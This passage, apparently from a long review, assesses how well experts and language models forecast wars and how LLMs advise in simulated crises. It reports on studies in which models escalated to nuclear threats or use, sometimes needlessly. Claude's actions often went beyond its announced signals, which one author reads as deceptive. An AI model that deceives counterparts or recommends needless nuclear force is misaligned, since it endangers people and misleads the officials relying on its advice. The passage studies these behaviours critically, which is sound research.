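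According to Treverton and Miles, senior officials who knew Yugoslavia well may have found the warning especially hard to accept. They name Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, and Lawrence Eagleburger, the deputy secretary of state. But they also report that Eagleburger came back from a visit in February 1990 with an assessment so grim that the White House asked US embassies to warn European governments. The French and British governments were dismissive. Officials who did believe the estimate complained that it gave them nothing to do. According to the estimate, the United States could hardly influence the outcome. Most of these officials were also busy with Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

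The longer record also shows how generously people can score forecasts that have no dates. Treverton and Miles count as accurate the judgement that Yugoslavia would hold together after its leader, Tito, died in 1980. They then quote Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, praising the agency for saying that "when he goes, this whole thing is likely to come apart". The country lasted another eleven years, so analysts get credit for predicting both its survival and its collapse. The 1990 estimate deserves its reputation mainly because it gave deadlines by which it could be proved wrong.

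### Ukraine, 2014 and 2022

Surveys taken before Russia's two attacks on Ukraine allow a rare comparison of regional specialists with their colleagues. The Teaching, Research and International Policy project, which regularly polls international relations scholars in the United States, asked 905 of them from 24 to 27 February 2014 whether Russian forces would intervene in Ukraine. Good Authority's *Who predicted Russia's military intervention?* reports that 14% said yes. Russian forces controlled Sevastopol's airport the day after the survey ended. Specialists on Russia or on security did slightly better than the rest, and scholars at the 25 top-ranked institutions did worst. Scholars who used qualitative methods did slightly worse than those who used quantitative methods, but the difference was too small to be meaningful.

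The scholars did much better the next time. For *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*, Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues (2022) asked whether Russia would use force within a year against Ukraine's army or in parts of Ukraine where Russia was not yet operating. The poll ran from 16 December 2021 to 31 January 2022, and about 16% of the scholars contacted took part. A random half of the participants got a question about China and Taiwan instead. *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* gives separate figures for regional specialists.

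| | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia will use force: all scholars (378) | 56% | 20% | 24% |
| Russia will use force: regional specialists (60) | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| China will use force against Taiwan: all scholars (341) | 11% | 69% | 21% |

The scholars' answers about Taiwan show that they did not simply expect war everywhere, which makes the Russian result more impressive. The regional specialists had no clear advantage. With only 60 of them, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. Entringer Garcia Blanes, Powers and colleagues (2022), in *Poll*, found a larger gap between scholars with deep expertise in international security (62% yes) and those who did not specialise in it (51%). Ordinary Americans may have done about as well. In the *Daily Survey* (2022), taken in late January, 62% of adults thought it very or fairly likely that Russia would invade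 Ukraine within two years, though the longer period and different wording make this only a rough comparison.

Even a small Russian advance in the Donbas would have counted as a "yes" to the survey question, so the survey does not show how many scholars expected an attack on Kyiv. Probably not many did. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, read the most prominent forecasts from the months before the invasion and found that they overwhelmingly called a full-scale invasion improbable. Leading Russia specialists were among the doubters. Most of them reasoned along the lines of Fearon's bargaining model, that a war would harm Russia so much that its leaders should prefer almost any alternative.

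These forecasters correctly judged how much an invasion would hurt Russia, but they wrongly assumed that Vladimir Putin saw this too. Driedger and Polianskii cite evidence that officials increasingly told him what he wanted to hear. Russia had not moved its foreign reserves out of reach before the West froze them. Putin had also been accepting larger risks in each operation since the 2008 war with Georgia. At the time, though, he seemed cautious because he had kept those wars small and Russia's losses low. Driedger and Polianskii, who had also thought an invasion unlikely, concede that the signs pointing to one were weak.

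They add that the better forecasts were more guarded and considered more causes, as Tetlock would expect. Their sample gives this only limited support, since even the guarded forecasters mostly leaned towards no invasion. Still, the difference matters for scoring. If the invasion happens, a forecast of 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49, while one of 5% gets 0.90.

The best public forecast came from the US government, which warned in early December 2021 that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. It had secret intelligence, but governments with access to intelligence still disagreed. As Russia Matters' *Parsing the Evidence* described the debate in January, Britain seemed fairly sure that Putin was not bluffing, while Germany and France seemed to think he was. American officials then badly overestimated how well the Russian army would fight.

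### Cases that people remember

Almost every case in a discussion like this one was chosen for its outcome. People remember Iran in 1979 as a failure of expertise because a revolution happened. They rarely review correct forecasts of stability, such as the forecast that Jordan's monarchy would survive 1994.

Suppose a specialist had predicted every January from 1982 to 2011 that Hosni Mubarak would still rule Egypt at the end of the year. The prediction would have been right 29 times out of 30. That record would not demonstrate skill, because a no-change baseline would have made the same forecasts, but one miss is also too little to show incompetence. Correctly predicting a country's collapse is weak evidence of skill too, because someone is always predicting that a given country will fall apart, and the few who turn out to be right become famous.

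A fair test starts from the forecasts and includes all of them. David Mandel and Alan Barnes did this in 2014 with 1,514 forecasts from Canadian government intelligence reports, to which the analysts had attached numerical probabilities. The analysts were good at telling what would happen from what would not, and senior analysts were better than junior ones. Their probabilities, when off, were mostly too cautious. This is a much better record than that of Tetlock's experts. Many of the questions were easy, and the analysts chose what to forecast, though any adviser does the same. They also worked in teams, with editors, and knew that their accuracy was being tracked.

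### What country studies found in a statistical model

Case studies can also test explanations drawn from datasets. Critics said Collier and Hoeffler's opportunity model of civil war ignored real grievances. In *Understanding Civil War*, Collier and Sambanis (2005) responded with 22 case studies, covering more than 30 civil wars, in which country specialists and other researchers applied the model to individual countries. The contributors asked whether the variables measured what they were supposed to measure, what the model had left out, and what sequence of events led to war. They also studied some cases where war did not break out.

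One of the project's main findings was that a regression can give the right answer for the wrong reason. The model treats a country as riskier if its largest ethnic group makes up 45% to 90% of the population, on the theory that such a majority can exploit the rest. Burundi meets this condition because roughly 85% of its people are Hutu. But for decades Tutsi army officers, mostly from the province of Bururi, ran the country, so the model rates Burundi as riskier based on the wrong group's dominance. The chapter on Burundi instead tabulates who held the leading posts, by ethnic group and region.

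Natural resources raised a similar problem. When the long rebellion in Aceh, Indonesia, began in 1976, the rebels were angry that revenue from the region's large gas fields went to Jakarta. They were not living off the gas, although a region with gas exports and a long rebellion seems to fit the idea that rebels loot commodity exports. Cutting off rebel finance would not have addressed their grievance, but giving Aceh a larger share of the revenue might have.

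Some important causes were not in the model. Rhodesia's intelligence service set up the Mozambican rebel movement Renamo, and South Africa later took over as its sponsor. Mozambique's poverty would have put it on any list of countries at high risk of war, but its national statistics did not include a neighbour's decision to start one.

The contributors also questioned which events counted as wars. Standard lists include the fighting in the Nigerian city of Kano in December 1980, when followers of the preacher Maitatsine clashed with the police and the army. Thousands died, enough to pass the threshold, but the sect had no rebel army trying to take over the state or secede. Kenya, by contrast, counted as peaceful in the data, although politically organised violence killed hundreds of people in the Rift Valley around the 1992 election. Someone who knew how politicians had used that violence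 would have worried about every close election afterwards, including the disputed one in December 2007, after which more than 1,000 Kenyans died.

This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because the contributors knew how each case had ended, and a good writer can find a convincing sequence of events leading to almost any outcome. Choosing the countries at random would have guarded better against convenient choices. Collier and Sambanis treat the case studies as a source of hypotheses. Researchers could then measure the proposed factors in every country and test the hypotheses again.

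One such hypothesis was that excluding ethnic groups from power makes conflict more likely. To test it, Andreas Wimmer, Lars-Erik Cederman and Brian Min asked about a hundred regional scholars which ethnic groups had a share of power in each country, for every year since 1946. In 2009 they reported that conflict was more likely where a large part of the population was excluded. Fearon and Laitin had found no such effect for their measure of ethnic diversity. Regional experts already knew which groups held power, but until that knowledge was collected as data, researchers could include only measures of diversity in their regressions.

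### Local knowledge in eastern Congo

A lack of local knowledge can undermine peacebuilding as well as forecasts. In *The Trouble with the Congo* (2010), the political scientist Séverine Autesserre examined why a large international effort failed to stop the violence in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo after the 2003 national peace deal. She drew on more than 330 interviews and long fieldwork. Autesserre argued that diplomats and United Nations staff saw the fighting as a product of national and regional politics, and so concentrated on organising elections. Much of the fighting was about who owned a particular piece of land or who would be the local chief. The peacebuilders tended to treat violence at that level as normal for Congo, and few had the training or contacts to do anything about it.

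A forecasting system would not have corrected them, because it would have shown high risk in the Kivu provinces every month, which everyone already knew, without identifying which quarrels to mediate.

Critics reply that outsiders keep the local quarrels alive. The M23 rebels captured the city of Goma in 2012 and again in January 2025, both times with Rwandan support according to United Nations experts, and no settlement between two villages could have prevented either capture. Autesserre wanted local work alongside national and regional diplomacy, and did not claim it would be enough on its own. The harder objection is that her evidence shows what the peacebuilders neglected, but not that addressing it would have led to better results.

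An experiment in Liberia partly supports her side. Christopher Blattman, Alexandra Hartman and Robert Blair reported in 2014 on a programme that taught residents of 86 towns, chosen at random from 246, how to settle disputes by negotiation. A year after the training, those towns had resolved more of their land disputes and had less violence than the others, but their residents also punished suspected wrongdoers without a trial more often. Liberia's civil war had ended in 2003, however, so the towns did not have to negotiate in the presence of an armed group with a foreign sponsor.

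## Language models as conflict forecasters

A language model's training data probably include more text about Liberia or Congo than any specialist could read. Its forecasts draw on that text and on whatever the user supplies, such as death counts, recent news or a tool for searching the web. The training data end at a cutoff date, so if a model with a cutoff in late 2023 forecasts conflict in March 2025 without newer information, its forecast takes no account of more than a year of events.

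### Memory and context

In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) tried to separate what models learned in training from what they draw from recent information. They asked GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, which anyone can download, to label the coming month in Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran as escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace. The test covered about 59 months per country between 2020 and 2024. In one condition the models got no recent information. In the other they got a summary of three months of news, two measures of the tone of the coverage, and weekly death counts.

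Without context, GPT-4 labeled 44 of 59 months in Sudan correctly (75%). Its other scores imply that it gave every month the same label, presumably "stable conflict". With context, it labeled 43 months correctly but predicted some of the changes, so its F1 score, averaged over the four labels, rose from 0.21 to 0.33. With context, F1 also rose from 0.16 to 0.20 in Iran, but it fell from 0.12 to 0.10 in Somalia.

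The largest gain, from 0.15 to 0.27 in Israel, is doubtful. Every Israeli score for GPT-4 with context matches Llama 2's score without context to four decimal places, and GPT-4's Ethiopian scores are the same with and without context. Somebody seems to have copied results into the wrong columns, so the comparison is weak evidence that context helps. The poor scores without context are more informative. Although GPT-4's training data covered most of these months, the model evidently retained little information about which ones were violent.

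### A test in 22 countries

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked whether language models do worse on wars that the press neglects. She divided the number of English-language news articles about each country by the number of events that ACLED recorded there. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, a 224-fold gap before rounding. Ukraine had 1.1 million articles but only 4.2 per event, because ACLED recorded more than 266,000 events there. Both counts depend on what journalists report, so the ratios are rough, but the gap between Myanmar and Israel is probably too large to be an artefact.

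The forecasting question was whether deaths over the next 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. The answer was yes in 132 of the 660 test cases, a base rate of 20%. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 had to answer from the name of the country and the dates. A logistic regression got no country name but did get eleven features of the latest 30 days of violence, such as total deaths and whether they were rising. These are the F1 scores:

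| | Least covered (53 escalations in 210 cases) | Middle (74 in 330) | Best covered (5 in 120) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Always "yes" | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Llama 3.3 with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

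Nemkova concludes that language models "do not forecast conflict — they categorize it". That describes their answers well. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 of the least covered cases, and GPT-4o predicted none in the best covered ones. But the study's design gave them little basis for doing anything else. Both models date from 2024, with training data that end around late 2023, and the test months run from about September 2023 to February 2026. Someone who knows only that the country is South Sudan and the month is June 2025 cannot tell it from May 2025, so the sensible answer is the same every month.

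The regression used data on recent deaths, which helps because escalation is measured relative to them. Suppose that 100 people die in a typical fortnight. After a quiet fortnight with 60 deaths, a return to normal is a rise of 67% and counts as escalation. After a fortnight with 150 deaths, the toll would have to pass 195 to count as escalation. The regression could therefore do well partly by identifying quiet periods, without detecting any sign of trouble. This may be how it flagged the escalation in Israel in October 2023, since no count of earlier deaths could have revealed that Hamas was about to attack.

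Even so, the regression was not very good. Its precision and recall imply about 256 alarms, of which 78 were right, a precision of 30%. Precision was about 25% for GPT-4o, 24% for Llama and 20% for random alarms. GPT-4o raised an alarm in only about four cases in ten but ties with "always yes" on F1, because raising an alarm in every case gives perfect recall, which raises F1.

GPT-4o's score of zero for the best covered countries is based on five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel. The other two countries in that group, Belarus and Poland, were at peace and had none. The link to press coverage is also weaker than the grouping suggests. Llama predicted escalation every month in both Myanmar, the least covered country, and Israel, the most covered. Its answers seem to follow a country's reputation as a war zone more than the number of articles about it. Nemkova acknowledges that the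 study cannot show that coverage is the cause.

The last two rows of the table are more worrying because the models had some evidence and mostly did worse. But they received only the number of violent events in each of three months, all before the 30 days of data that the regression used, and no death counts. The effect also varied a lot. In Myanmar, GPT-4o went from raising an alarm every month to raising five alarms that caught all three escalations. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, it went from catching six of seven escalations to catching none.

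An aid agency should not give a 2024 model only the names of countries and ask which will get worse next month. This test does not show whether a current model would beat the regression if it had the same death counts.

### More evidence, and help from statistical models

Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, gave the same two models much more information. The input for each case included 60 days of ACLED statistics, economic indicators, news topics and the scores of two machine-learning models. The task was to predict whether deaths over the next 14 days would exceed 130% of the recent level. The main test had 310 cases in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, of which 65 were escalations.

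Asked for a single forecast, GPT-4o caught one of the 65 escalations, for an F1 of 0.028, although it had raised alarms in four cases out of ten when given only the country. Llama's F1 was 0.278. Nemkova and Indukuri then had the models reconsider. In the full procedure, the model names the main source of its uncertainty and gets an instruction for handling it. For example, it has to compare the sources one by one if they conflict, or adjust its baseline if the situation has changed. Llama's F1 rose to 0.379, and the share of escalations it caught rose from 38% to 68%.

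Always answering "yes" would have scored 0.347 on these cases, so most of that improvement only brought Llama up to a trivial baseline. Choosing the source of uncertainty at random scored 0.338, not significantly worse than choosing it properly, and with GPT-4o the random choice did slightly better. Even after recalibration, every version of the Llama system had a Brier score of about 0.166, the same as forecasting the 21% base rate for every case (0.21 × 0.79 ≈ 0.166).

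In 300 further cases from twelve other countries, the full procedure scored 0.280 and the single forecast 0.260, which is not a significant difference. The language models saw the output of two machine-learning models that have no separate score, so it is unclear whether the language models improved on that output or lost information from it.

A language model can be worth consulting even if it is the weaker forecaster. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, combined forecasts roughly like this:

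combined forecast = g + λ(f − g)

Here g is the existing forecast, f is the language model's, and λ is how far to move from g towards f. Suppose half the countries on a list have a 30% risk of conflict and the other half have a 10% risk. A statistical model gives them all 20%, for a Brier score of 0.160. A language model distinguishes the two groups but overestimates the risk in the first, giving 50% and 10%, for a score of 0.170. Moving the statistical forecast 40% of the way towards the language model's gives 32% and 16%, for a score of 0.152, which is better than either forecast alone.

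Tiwari and colleagues estimated such weights from past results on 4,974 questions of all kinds. The best single language model was a quarter worse than the existing forecasts, but the combination was about 3% better than them. On the 72 questions that used ACLED data, the combination scored 0.149 and a time-series forecast 0.155, a small gain on a small sample. However, the four language models were modest and could not search for news. They also got more weight where few people were trading or forecasting, about 20% on average compared with 3% in the busiest markets and crowds. If that holds for wars, language models would add most to forecasts of conflicts that few people follow.

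### How a back-test leaks

All these results come from back-tests, in which researchers ask a model about events that have already happened. In the civil war studies that Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined, leakage came mostly from how researchers had filled gaps in their data, but with language models it can also happen in other ways.

When a language model is tested on a past conflict, its training data may include the outcome. Telling the model to ignore that information is not enough, according to earlier work cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026). Researchers therefore choose events after the model's training cutoff. They usually let the model search the web, because it would be at a disadvantage without news since the cutoff.

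Search results can also leak outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) includes a question on whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by 11 July 2025. The news summary prepared for the model dated from 6 October and reported that the question "has already been resolved". Filtering pages by date catches only some of these leaks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search result that passed such a filter. The page explained the mechanics of the Electoral College and did not directly reveal an outcome, but it was relevant to the query only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

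*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) used four layers of protection against leaks, including a second language model that checked for them. An audit still found later information in 1.5% of the search results that got through. A forecasting agent reads many results, which raises its risk of seeing a leak. If it reads 20 and leaks are independent, the chance that at least one contains later information is 1 − 0.985²⁰, or 26%.

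The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Someone who uses later news reports to write questions about Sudan in October 2025 will probably ask whether the Rapid Support Forces would capture El Fasher, because they did. A forecaster working in September would have faced similar questions about towns that did not fall. If the questions are written afterwards, a model can do well just by assuming that whatever they mention will happen.

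Leakage inflates scores, so it can't explain why GPT-4o and Llama scored low, but it is a reason to be suspicious of high scores in back-tests of newer models.

### Contests with people

The best protection is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests this way between AI systems and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. But a team of all 274 AI entrants scored 12 points below the professionals, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual system.

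In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) reports that in late August an AI system was leading the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, where people and machines compete, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

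ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 its operator, the Forecasting Research Institute, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, so the comparison with newer systems relies on a statistical adjustment. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. It also objects that many systems are given the prediction-market price for a question and may simply copy it. Forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

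Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer. It also cites Metaculus's professional forecasters as winning "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but not in 2026. The worry about copying market prices is fair, but it matters less for a war in the Sahel, where there may be none.

These contests cover topics from elections to share prices, and their headline results don't include a separate score for wars. ForecastBench comes closest, because ACLED is one of the five sources for its "dataset questions", which ask whether a published number will exceed some value. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. Murphy tested a system that used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 of these questions. Its Brier score was about 0.14, compared with 0.17 for a baseline that forecast the base rate for each type of question. But the 200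 questions also covered share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia data, so the score doesn't show how well the system forecast conflict.

Nobody seems to have published the obvious test, which is to have a leading language model forecast the same monthly deaths as VIEWS, with the same recent data, and compare its forecasts with those of Conflictology and the better statistical models. Based on the contests, a 2026 model would probably do much better than GPT-4o did. But the contests don't show that it would beat a model trained on millions of records of past violence, or that it would predict a new war in a peaceful country.

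### The Iran war of 2026

Li and colleagues studied one war in detail, the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began after the training cutoffs of the models they tested. They chose 11 moments at the start of the war, between 27 February and 6 March 2026. At each one, they gave several models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, only the news published up to then. They asked the models 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

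On 27 February, the day before the first strikes, the models generally rated the crisis as having gone beyond routine threats. Their forecasts differed on the talks in Geneva, where Omani mediators were reporting progress. GPT-5.4 and Gemini treated the military build-up mainly as leverage and gave more weight to a diplomatic outcome. Claude wrote that such a large deployment had "created its own momentum" and gave diplomacy a much lower chance of success. Claude's forecast was right, but the same argument would have failed if the talks had succeeded, and armies have often massed without attacking.

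After the strikes began, the models gave little weight to Iran's threats of a war without limits and predicted that it would aim at military targets, on the grounds that anything more would endanger the regime. Similar reasoning misled many Russia specialists before February 2022, when they assumed that a government would avoid steps likely to ruin it. On 6 March, Iran apologised to neighbouring countries, which suggests that its retaliation had gone beyond military targets.

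Li and colleagues found the models more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics with many actors, such as signals between governments or a change of leader. This finding is plausible, but they based it mainly on reading the answers rather than scoring them. They also chose the 11 moments and wrote the questions knowing that a war had broken out, so the choice of questions may have contained hints about later events even though the models had no later news. Because the study covers only one war, it can't show whether a model that predicted that war would also have predicted one in a crisis that ended peacefully.

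## Language models as advisers in simulated and real crises

Advice to a leader is harder to score than a forecast, because nobody sees what would have happened under the rejected option. Most researchers therefore put language models in simulated crises and record what the models choose. This measures how readily a model escalates under particular conditions, but not how good its advice is, since escalation is sometimes the right choice.

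### The first simulations

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated a world of eight invented countries and had one language model at a time make the decisions for all of them. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. GPT-4-Base behaved most extremely, but it had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm as chatbots are, and a ministry would probably not have used it.

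Rivera's simulation had no human players. In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues had teams drawn from 214 national-security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate teams in the same crisis. The human and simulated teams broadly agreed, but the models' responses could be more aggressive and shifted when the scenario changed. Telling a model that the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference. The game had no nuclear options, and its models are long out of date. Its design is still better than most later ones because it compares models with people playing under the same rules.

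### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran a much longer simulation for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

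On each turn, a model chose from 30 options adapted from the "escalation ladder" that the American strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Payne gave the options values from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only verbal descriptions. A model first assessed the situation, then forecast its opponent's next move. Next it announced what it would do, called its signal, and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time.

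Excluding games the models played against copies of themselves, Claude won 8 of its 12 games, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. GPT-5.2 lost all 4 of its games in scenarios without a deadline and won 6 of the 8 in scenarios with one.

Payne reports how often each model reached four levels of the ladder. The percentages correspond to the following counts out of 14 appearances, since a game against a copy gives a model two:

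| | Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Payne labels the 450 level "tactical use" and writes that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use, a figure that news coverage repeated. But the options at 850 and 950 are threats, so a model that went straight from conventional fighting to 850 would count as having used nuclear weapons even if it fired none. The 95% is therefore the maximum share of games that saw actual tactical nuclear use.

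The table allows a rough correction. In three of its appearances, Claude reached 450 but not 850, so it must have used nuclear weapons. In the other nine, it may only have threatened to. Claude therefore used them in 3 to 12 appearances, Gemini in 8 to 11 and GPT-5.2 in 6 to 9. Claude looks the most prone to nuclear use in the table, but it may have used these weapons the least often.

Only one of the three all-out wars was deliberate. Gemini chose it by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950) and an expanded nuclear campaign (725), and the simulation's random accidents raised both to all-out war (1,000). Some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself, but the main text makes clear that it did not.

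Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and the models used none of them in about 650 choices. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which they did 45 times. Payne finds this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

### How far the rules drive the result

The scoring helps explain the refusal to concede. Each turn, the side with the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gets five points ahead wins by knockout. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, but the game does not otherwise penalize a player for starting a nuclear war. The game ends in mutual destruction only if both sides choose all-out war on the same turn, so a side that launches everything alone can win, even against an opponent with hundreds of warheads.

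Payne's game leaves almost no room for the kind of deal that both sides prefer to war in Fearon's bargaining model. Any territory one side gains, the other loses, and the game cannot end in a negotiated settlement. In 1962, Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba and received a secret promise that American missiles would leave Turkey. A player who made a similar withdrawal in Payne's game would only lose ground, so a model that never concedes may just be playing to win.

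The rules don't fully explain how the models played, though. Under the same scoring, GPT-5.2 mostly held back when there was no deadline, although this made it lose. When it played a copy of itself in an alliance scenario, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Differences between models in the same game are therefore better evidence than the overall rate of escalation.

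The effect of deadlines is plausible, but the evidence is limited. If deadlines made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall among its eight deadline games by chance about 3% of the time. The deadline scenarios also had different stories, including threats to a regime's survival, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories. Late escalation could also bring a very large gain. In one 12-turn game, Claude was 3.98 points ahead on turn 11. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won by knockout, so the balance moved by about nine points in at most two turns. If one threat can erase an opponent's lead, a losing player has reason to escalate just before time runs out.

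Accidents in the games could only increase escalation. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of taking effect one to three rungs higher on the escalation ladder than the model chose, and only the player whose action it was knew it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. In real crises, mistakes can also reduce escalation, as when a unit fails to carry out an order, and leaders can telephone each other to explain.

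The rules also limit what the signals can show. A player saw its opponent's signal only on the next turn, alongside the action itself, so a signal could not make anyone back down in advance and could work only by shaping a reputation. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but 70% of its actions in the middle range and 60% of those at the top went further than it had announced. Payne reads this as cunning, a way to build trust and then exploit it. GPT-5.2's most dramatic surprise involved no deception about the final move. It signalled 725 and chose 725, and an accident then escalated the action further.

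Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. Schelling argued that a nuclear threat works because both sides fear the war it might start. In the simulation, a player who backed down was likely to lose anyway, so the result is weak evidence that threats would fail between real states.

Some of the quotations that make the models sound like distinct characters closely resemble their instructions. Gemini described its style as "intuitive with bravado", the phrase that its leader's profile uses to describe how he makes decisions. Models also argued that they had to act because the opportunity might not come again. Payne counts this as support for theories about rising powers, but the scenario included exactly that claim. He answers the general worry that models echo their instructions by noting that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is a fair answer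 about the differences between models, but not about the source of their arguments.

Payne's simulation had no human players, and experts given the same scoring might also have escalated. History is a poor comparison for a game in which nobody dies, although Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. The simulation does show that a model that seems restrained in one scenario can become very aggressive in another, which is a good reason not to trust a single test. It is much weaker evidence of how often a model would advise a real president to use nuclear weapons.

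### Benchmarks with many short questions

Benchmarks cover far more cases than crisis simulations but leave out the back-and-forth of a crisis. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, and the company Scale AI published two such benchmarks. The earlier, the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark of 2025, tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave more escalatory recommendations than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

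The newer Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, by Jensen and colleagues, has 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, the model advises a nuclear-armed state in a crisis and picks one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The other 75 concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Swapping in different countries and adding sentences to some versions turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options randomly reordered each time.

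The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of GLM's were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers, and it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation (58%). These rates are far below those in Payne's games, probably in part because each question stood alone, so the model was not losing territory to an opponent and had no earlier threats to carry out. The counts also differ because a game of twenty turns gives a model twenty chances to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

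All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. If every prompt had been equally uncertain, 43% full agreement would mean that a model gave its usual answer about 84% of the time, and at least four answers would have agreed on about 83% of prompts. The actual 67% is much lower, so a model must be almost always consistent on some prompts and closer to a coin toss on others. A minister who asks a question only once cannot tell whether the model would usually give the same answer. Some of the disagreement comes from the random order of the options and some from the randomness that developers build into a model's answers.

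Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. That choice may be sensible, since North Korea's conventional forces are much weaker than those of the United States and its allies. It may also reflect a stereotype from the news. Jensen and colleagues say that their study design cannot show whether such differences are appropriate. The pattern could matter to other governments, because an official in Seoul might ask the same model what North Korea is likely to do next.

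To test framing, the researchers added two sentences, one saying that the state's survival was in danger and the other raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. This made nuclear answers more common for three of the eight models. Because the two sentences always appeared together, it is unclear whether the danger or the suggestion caused the increase.

The benchmark has no correct answers, so a buyer can use it to learn that two models differ and that one of them is erratic, but not which one gives better advice.

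### Changing the language of the prompt

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether a model's decision depends on the language of the prompt. In the test, two countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource in a ten-round game. The first nine rounds are fixed, and the model advises Alpha on the tenth. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, so a launch wins the game with no possibility of retaliation. The model is told that Alpha's leadership expects to win, and the prompt does not mention civilians or ethics.

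In one version, Alpha is losing and can win only by launching. In another the two sides are level. In the third, Alpha is so far ahead that it will win anyway, which makes a launch pointless. These are the percentages of 30 runs in which a model launched in that third version:

| | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
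| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53 | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 93 |

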